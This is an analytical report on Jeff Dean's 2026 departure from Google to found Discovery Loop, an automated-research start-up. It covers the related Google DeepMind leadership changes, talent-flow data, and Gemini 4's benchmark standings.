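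The third part is the vaguest. A "research framework" could be software, like TensorFlow or JAX, that both companies would develop and use, or an agreement on which research they will share. Pichai doesn't specify which he means or who would own the results. This matters because Dean and Ghemawat spent their careers on this kind of infrastructure, and Google still depends on much of it.

Pichai didn't mention the departure until the end of his memo, where he praised Dean and Ghemawat warmly but didn't name Vinyals or Le, even though Vinyals was a technical co-lead of Gemini. Hassabis didn't mention any of the four in his note to the same staff.

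### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop wants AI agents to carry out the whole cycle of research. An agent proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment to test it, analyzes the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. In machine learning, for example, an agent might guess that a larger step size would train a small network faster. It would train the network with each step size, keep the better one and try another change. Radical Ventures, one of the two lead investors, described thousands of experiments running in parallel without human intervention. The company is starting with machine learning research and intends to move on to engineering, medicine, materials science and clean energy.

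The plan is very broad. A slide from the founders' investor pitch, reproduced by The AI Corner, covers all 14 of the US National Academy of Engineering's Grand Challenges, a 2008 list that includes affordable solar power, fusion energy and better medicines. Another of the 14 is to engineer the tools of scientific discovery, which nearly describes the company itself.

*The Jeff Dean Canon*, a guide to his work published that August, presents the company, like MapReduce and his other systems, as a case of Dean finding the piece of infrastructure that is holding everyone back and removing the limit. The comparison works well for machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program. The AI Corner quoted Dean as saying, "Particularly in a lot of domains, you can fully computerize that whole loop." In other domains the limit is physical. If cells take two weeks to grow, an agent that analyzes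 the results in a second saves almost no time, although it may choose better experiments or run more of them in parallel.

An automated loop also needs a reliable way to score its results. This can be hard, as it was with AlphaChip, where layouts that did well on the scoring formula did not necessarily make better finished chips. Running thousands of experiments also produces false successes. If 1,000 useless changes each have a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, about 50 will pass the first test. Repeating the test independently would cut these to two or three, so an automated laboratory has to use part of its computing power to recheck apparent improvements.

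*Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced on December 2, 2026, that the company had raised $1.2 billion. A seed round, the first substantial money a start-up raises, is usually a few million dollars. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, joined by Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet. Kleiner Perkins was also one of the two main investors in Google's $25 million round in June 1999, shortly before Dean started there.

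More than 200 individuals invested too. They include several people with ties to Dean's career at Google:

- Geoffrey Hinton, who worked with him on distillation
- Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet
- John Hennessy, who became Alphabet's chairman in 2018
- Vint Cerf, a designer of the internet's basic protocols who joined Google in 2005

The company had 43 people by then, so it had raised about $28 million per person. Thousands had applied within a day of the launch, and the founders held more than 400 in-person interviews, mostly at a café, before they had an office. Dean wrote that three of the 43 hold the ACM Prize in Computing. Two of them are Dean and Ghemawat, who won it together in 2012.

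HedgeCo's *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that the team has written its own basic software, including a distributed file system, a scheduler that assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster, a system for tracking changes to code, and a harness through which AI agents write and test programs. Dean and Ghemawat helped build much the same tools for Google's engineers two decades earlier, but the new tools are used largely by agents.

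Dean reported that these agents had already run more than 5,000 automated loops to improve the company's models and systems. He wrote that the company was at least ten times as productive per person as what its founders had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics". That would make its 43 people as productive as at least 430 elsewhere. The number of loops shows that the system works at some scale, but doesn't measure how much any loop improved the models or systems. The productivity figure depends heavily on which metrics he used and which organizations he had in mind.

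Discovery Loop has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies. It has not disclosed its valuation and has said little about what it intends to sell.

### New roles for Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu

Dean's exit was only part of the news on August 5. In the same memo, Pichai changed the leadership of Google DeepMind.

| Person | Previous role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |
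| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind | Senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind |

Hassabis also continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Pichai did not name a new chief executive for Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu remained Google's chief AI architect. He reports directly to Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, other advanced AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers.

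Pichai and Hassabis both presented the change as something Hassabis wanted. Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis focus on the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Hassabis wrote that he was handing over daily operations to make time for "the big picture". He also wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while", which fits reports that Kavukcuoglu had supervised the models for more than a year.

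Fortune (2026) reported that staff in London were shocked by the change in Hassabis's role and wondered whether he had been promoted or demoted. Pichai wrote on X that Hassabis was "stepping up", while Axios wrote in its headline that he was "stepping aside". Hassabis gained a title that covers all of Alphabet, but he has less formal authority because he now advises on models that someone else controls.

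The London staff heard about Hassabis at the end of their working day and about Dean minutes later. This matches Dean's timeline, since 9 a.m. in California is 5 p.m. in London. In *Google's Mind Is Now Less Deep*, Siegler thought the timing was the most interesting part of the day's news.

Pichai explained each move separately and did not connect them. By his account, he and Hassabis had been discussing the new role for a long time, while Dean's plan was a few weeks old. If both explanations are accurate, neither decision caused the other. But Google chose to announce them together, and Gemini's problems gave Pichai a reason to change its leadership whatever Dean decided.

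### Alphabet's share price

Dean's letter went out at noon in New York, four hours before the stock market closed. Alphabet's shares were down 5% at one point that day, according to 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4*. They recovered slightly before the close. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), published that evening, reported a loss of more than 4% for the day.

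The share price fell in reaction to the whole shake-up. Investors learned about Dean and Hassabis within minutes of each other and already knew that Google's best model was months late, so it's impossible to tell from the share price how much of the loss was due to Dean's departure.

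## August to December 2026: what Google lost and what it kept

Dean held two formal posts when he left Google and did several other things that were in nobody's job description. Google has named a clear successor for only part of this work.

| Function | Before | After August 6, 2026 | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist of Google | Dean | Apparently nobody | Fair for August, weak for later months |
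| Technical co-lead of Gemini | Dean, Vinyals and, until June, Shazeer | Kavukcuoglu oversees the models; Google did not name the technical leads under him | Good for Kavukcuoglu, poor for the others |
| Senior Fellow | Dean and Ghemawat | Nobody | Fair |
| Joint design of chips, software and models | Dean, among many others | Probably Amin Vahdat's and Kavukcuoglu's teams | Weak |
| Recruiting and mentoring | Dean, informally | No single person | Anecdotal |
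| Senior voice on contested uses of AI | Dean, informally | Possibly Hassabis | Weak |

### The chief scientist's post

Hassabis became chief scientist at Alphabet on the day Dean announced that he was leaving Google. The title was new, according to Cai in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. The timing makes it easy to mistake Hassabis for Dean's replacement, as Montti (2026) did in *Google Chief Scientist Who Helped Build Modern Search And AI Steps Away*.

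Hassabis's work also differs from Dean's. Dean helped set the direction of research at both Google DeepMind and Google Research. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would explore research and strategy related to AGI's effects on society, and would have few direct reports. In his memo, Pichai gave Hassabis no role in Google Research.

The memo did not name a new chief scientist of Google either. In late August, *Featured authors*, Google's page about the executives who write for its blog, gave the titles of 11 people, none of whom was Google's chief scientist. This is weak evidence on its own, because someone could hold the post without writing for the blog, but Google does not appear to have announced an appointment since.

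Leaving Dean's post empty matters less than it would at most companies, because the post gave him no authority over staff or budgets. Google lost a senior scientist whose job covered both research units. Manyika still runs one and Kavukcuoglu now runs the other, so coordination between the units presumably depends on the two men and Pichai.

### Gemini's technical leadership

Gemini lost all three of its technical co-leads in seven weeks. Shazeer announced on June 18 that he was going to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Dean's last day was August 6, and Vinyals left with him.

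Siegler counted Kavukcuoglu as a fourth co-lead and the only one remaining. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of developing the models in his memo. It is less clear who took over the technical work, because Hassabis mentioned other leads in his note to staff without naming them.

Dean's exit may not have been the most damaging of the three in the short run. By May he was spending much of his time on future hardware, while Vinyals was focused on agents, where Gemini was behind its rivals. Vinyals and Le had also written an influential 2014 paper with Ilya Sutskever on training a network to turn one sequence of words into another, such as an English sentence into French.

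### The Senior Fellow rank

Dean and Ghemawat were Google's only Senior Fellows when Willison (2018) wrote about them. According to Siegler, they were still the only two in August 2026, so Google now has none. Pichai's memo also calls Ghemawat a Senior Fellow. Someone else could have reached the rank and left in between, but there is no sign of it.

The rank carried no duties that Google had to reassign. It was valuable partly because it showed engineers that they could rise as high as senior executives by doing technical work. Google can promote others to it, though it had apparently found only two candidates in its first 27 years.

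### Chips, software and models

*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) credited Dean with starting the TPU program. The chip's developers gave him less credit, but he did spend years passing information between chip designers and the people who trained models on the chips.

Amin Vahdat, whom Google listed in August as its chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, is the most obvious person to continue this work. His title covers the area, but it does not show that he has taken on Dean's role, which depended on knowing both groups well and having worked with them for years. The engineers who design the TPUs are still at Google, apart from any who have left individually.

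Google also kept some access to Dean and Ghemawat through its research agreement with Discovery Loop, though Dean will put his own company first.

It will take years to find out whether Dean's departure hurt Google's chips. On the timescale he described, a chip that Google began designing just after he left would arrive in about August 2028 and have to suit the models of 2031 or 2032. Most of the TPUs that Google installs before August 2028 will come from designs begun while he was there.

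### Recruiting and mentoring

Dean had recruited both of his fellow co-leads, and he influenced the careers of many less famous people. On the day Dean left, Paul Haahr of Google's search team shared a blog post titled "How I have Jeff Dean to thank for my job at Google", which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced.

It is harder to establish whether people also stayed because of him. Hayden Field, who covers AI for The Verge, said in its *Does Google even want to win at AI?* that, according to her sources, Dean was keeping many people at Google. She expected large numbers of people to leave within months. One current employee told her that colleagues saw his exit as part of a continuing brain drain that would probably lead to mediocrity.

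These are a few people's impressions from the week after a shock. Shazeer, Jumper and others had left while Dean was still there, so his presence did not keep everyone. Google cannot appoint someone to take over this function, because a new leader can screen résumés and offer large bonuses but will not have worked with half the company's senior engineers for 20 years.

### A senior voice on contested uses

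The same employee told Field that many colleagues considered Dean's exit a blow to morality at Google. Dean had publicly opposed mass surveillance and signed the brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Pichai did not give anyone else responsibility for moral questions in his memo.

Hassabis could become the senior critic. He signed the same 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, and his new job is about AI's effects on society. But he has less formal authority than before, and he was running Google DeepMind when Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon. With Dean's departure, Google lost an executive who was willing to speak publicly, though he was also there when it signed the agreement and had not been able to block it.

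Employees have other ways to object. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". London staff who want a union have had little success so far. Nolan reported that Google refused to recognize a union voluntarily and instead offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides then disagreed about which employees the union would represent. Some employees worried that the unit's new leadership in California would be less willing to compromise. Google said it would negotiate in good faith.

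### What Google kept

Dean's best-known systems did not depend on him day to day. Other engineers had been maintaining and replacing them for years, and Google had stopped relying on MapReduce long before he left. Google still owns the code, but it lost two people who remembered why many parts of the code work as they do. That knowledge can matter during an unusual failure or a major redesign.

Axios listed Google's other advantages as its chips, its cloud business and profitable products that can pay for AI development. Kan and colleagues wrote that the cloud division's revenue had more than doubled in a year. They argued that the division was benefiting in the short term from Google DeepMind's problems.

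Kavukcuoglu provided the most continuity. He joined DeepMind early and started its deep learning team. He also led work on WaveNet, which generates realistic speech, and DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. When Google made him its chief AI architect in 2025, Reuters reported that he would answer to Pichai in that role while remaining DeepMind's chief technology officer under Hassabis. After the change in August, he no longer answered to Hassabis.

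A source told Axios that he had been good at handling Google's complicated internal politics. One of Cai's sources said that senior people in Google Cloud welcomed his promotion because he had worked with them more than Hassabis had. They expected him to make Gemini more useful for products that customers would pay for.

Google also kept Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on AI. One DeepMind engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on" and could not remember seeing Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visited California. The engineer's account is only one person's experience, but it suggests that Gemini's staff in California already looked to other leaders.

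### Rival judgments in August

Wired called the news a "devastating blow". Steven Levy, who had written about Dean and Ghemawat in *In the Plex*, compared their exit to Mick Jagger and Keith Richards leaving the Rolling Stones to start a new band. Peter Liu, a former Google employee, wrote in a since-deleted post that Gemini's leadership had left and more people would follow. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Cai that Google had a deep bench but would feel the loss of the four founders "for some time".

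The Information took the opposite view, that the news "doesn't mean much". Kavukcuoglu was already running Google DeepMind day to day, and Erin Woo, a reporter at The Information, had heard from people inside Google that Dean had become less central to Gemini.

Several other reports support the point about Kavukcuoglu. The claim about Dean is based on office talk, though it fits the time he was spending on hardware. Even if it is right, it applies only to his work on Gemini. He could matter less to the next model and still be important for recruiting, planning chips or deciding what to research.

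Siegler called the departures an exodus but thought they might help Google. He included Peter Norvig, a longtime leader of Google's research, who was going to a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence. He argued that Google had too many people in charge, which had led it to build a dozen competing chat apps and, more recently, a dozen AI coding projects. With one person running Google DeepMind and working more closely with the rest of the company, he thought Google might finish more of what it started. Siegler had worked at Google's venture fund for 11 years but said he had no inside information.

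Three engineers at Google DeepMind told Nolan that the unit was losing its independence because it no longer had a chief executive, and that power was moving from London to California. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend. Another said that Google usually responded with a huge reorganization when something was going badly. A spokesperson denied that power was moving and said the unit would keep its own leadership and research freedom.

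These complaints are mostly about Hassabis's new role. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the role change and Dean's exit were not connected, so the events at Google DeepMind in August should not all be attributed to losing Dean.

On August 7, Kan and colleagues gave the harshest verdict. They no longer considered Google DeepMind a frontier lab, meaning one of the few developers of the most advanced models. In a passage The Verge quoted, they wrote that its "odds of reaching the state of the art again have dropped to zero". They blamed a slow, bureaucratic and timid culture, not the loss of Dean or Shazeer. If they were right, Google would have had much the same problem had Dean stayed.

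FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected Google to lose less talent than the headlines suggested, but thought it was further behind its rivals than most people realized. Albergotti (2026), in *Google doesn’t need the LLM crown*, put Google's best models six months behind on coding. He thought Google might never lead again, but that this probably did not matter because the competition had shifted to using AI for practical tasks.

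Field rejected the claim that Google had no chance, since Gemini 3 had been in first place only months earlier. She thought Google could reach the top again if it put all its effort into products. But she worried that a company that invested less in long-term research would keep catching up with its competitors' ideas instead of having its own.

### The figures on staff moves

The best numbers on hiring come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical specialists work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's findings on August 27. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

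| Measure | Google DeepMind | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People hired for each one who left | About 12 in the second quarter of 2023; about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | In 2025: Meta 3, OpenAI 5.7, Anthropic 22 |
| Share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 49% in 2022–23; 18.6% in 2025–26 | The sharpest fall Zeki recorded for a major AI lab in any region |
| Annual growth in research and engineering staff | 27% | OpenAI 97%, Anthropic 152% |
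| Where people who left in the past year went | 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI | |

Google DeepMind was still growing, although its ratio of hires to exits fell sixfold. The ratio alone does not show whether it was hiring fewer people, losing more or both. The figure for 2026 covers an unfinished quarter, while those for its competitors cover the whole of 2025. The regional share could have fallen even if Google DeepMind had hired as many people as before, because other laboratories were expanding in Europe.

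Nolan also reported a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems, based on these specialists making up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. That is a loss in proportion, but the number of specialists may still have grown. If 200 people joined and 100 left, Google DeepMind would have gained 31 specialists and lost 19. The number of specialists would shrink only if it hired fewer than about 1.2 people overall for each one who left. The percentages also don't measure experience, so a new graduate counts the same as someone who has trained several generations of models.

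In other fields, Google DeepMind gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science and lost ground in computer vision. Zeki counted 29 authors on the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 of whom had left.

Zeki suggested that stricter rules on publishing had made the laboratory less attractive to researchers. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some commercially sensitive papers for six months. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left earlier in 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

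None of this measures the effect of Dean's exit. Zeki excluded managers and executives, so it probably did not count Dean. It compiled the data in the month he left, and most of the decline came earlier. Testing Field's prediction would require comparing exits in the months after August with those before. No exits as prominent as August's seem to have followed by early December, but most researchers change jobs without making the news.

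### From Gemini 3.5 Pro to Gemini 4

Google's models recovered faster than one would expect from its staffing figures. In June, FutureSearch predicted that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out around July 1, with an 80% chance of release by August 6 if it did not arrive unusually early, but the model was still in testing on August 10. Pesce claimed in *And Then There Were Two*, a post on a personal blog, that Google had quietly cancelled it. There is no good confirmation of that, and it is unclear what became of the model.

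Gemini 4 soon made the question less important. Artificial Analysis followed Google's progress on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests:

| Date | Google model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third |

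In August, Google was sixth or seventh among developers. Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) that Carbon had taken first place, scoring nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Only selected users could try Carbon at the time.

Carbon was also less likely than some rivals to guess when it could not answer a question correctly. It guessed on 11% of such questions and declined to answer the rest, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50%. Argon guessed on only 4%, so Google had gained overall ability but lost some caution.

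Google lost the lead within three weeks. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis placed Neon behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task, a large improvement in the area engineers had blamed for Google's delays. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, after a summer of missed deadlines.

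In less than 12 weeks, Google disproved the prediction that it had no chance of reaching the top again. Albergotti's doubt that it would ever lead again was also too pessimistic, though his argument that Google did not need to lead still holds. Field's forecast has held up best so far, since Google caught up and its competitors then moved ahead again.

### Why Gemini 4 doesn't settle the question

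Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by the time Dean left, and in his memo of August 5 Hassabis wrote of "great progress" on it. Carbon reached first place 83 days after Dean's last day. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had been Gemini's technical co-leads while Google was planning the new generation, so they probably deserve part of the credit for its success.

Kavukcuoglu's team still had to finish, test and release the models, and it did so quickly. This is good evidence against the fear that losing the co-leads would halt Gemini. It also gives some support to The Information's view that Kavukcuoglu was already in charge. But a team can complete a plan well and later struggle to come up with the next one.

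Some of Dean's earlier research took years to reach Google's main models. He and his colleagues published a large mixture-of-experts model in 2017, and Google adopted the approach for Gemini in 2024. A 2015 paper he co-wrote described distillation, which became essential to the Flash models almost a decade later. Google's 2026 benchmark scores would not show whether the company had become less likely to start such work or more likely to abandon it early.

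The effect of Dean's departure on Google can't be known for certain, because nobody can observe what would have happened if he had stayed. Later models will be better evidence than Gemini 4, especially those that Google plans and trains entirely after August 2026. Even then, it will be difficult to separate the effect of his absence from the effects of Kavukcuoglu's decisions, the loss of Shazeer and Vinyals, and the amount of computing power that Google sets aside for its own models.
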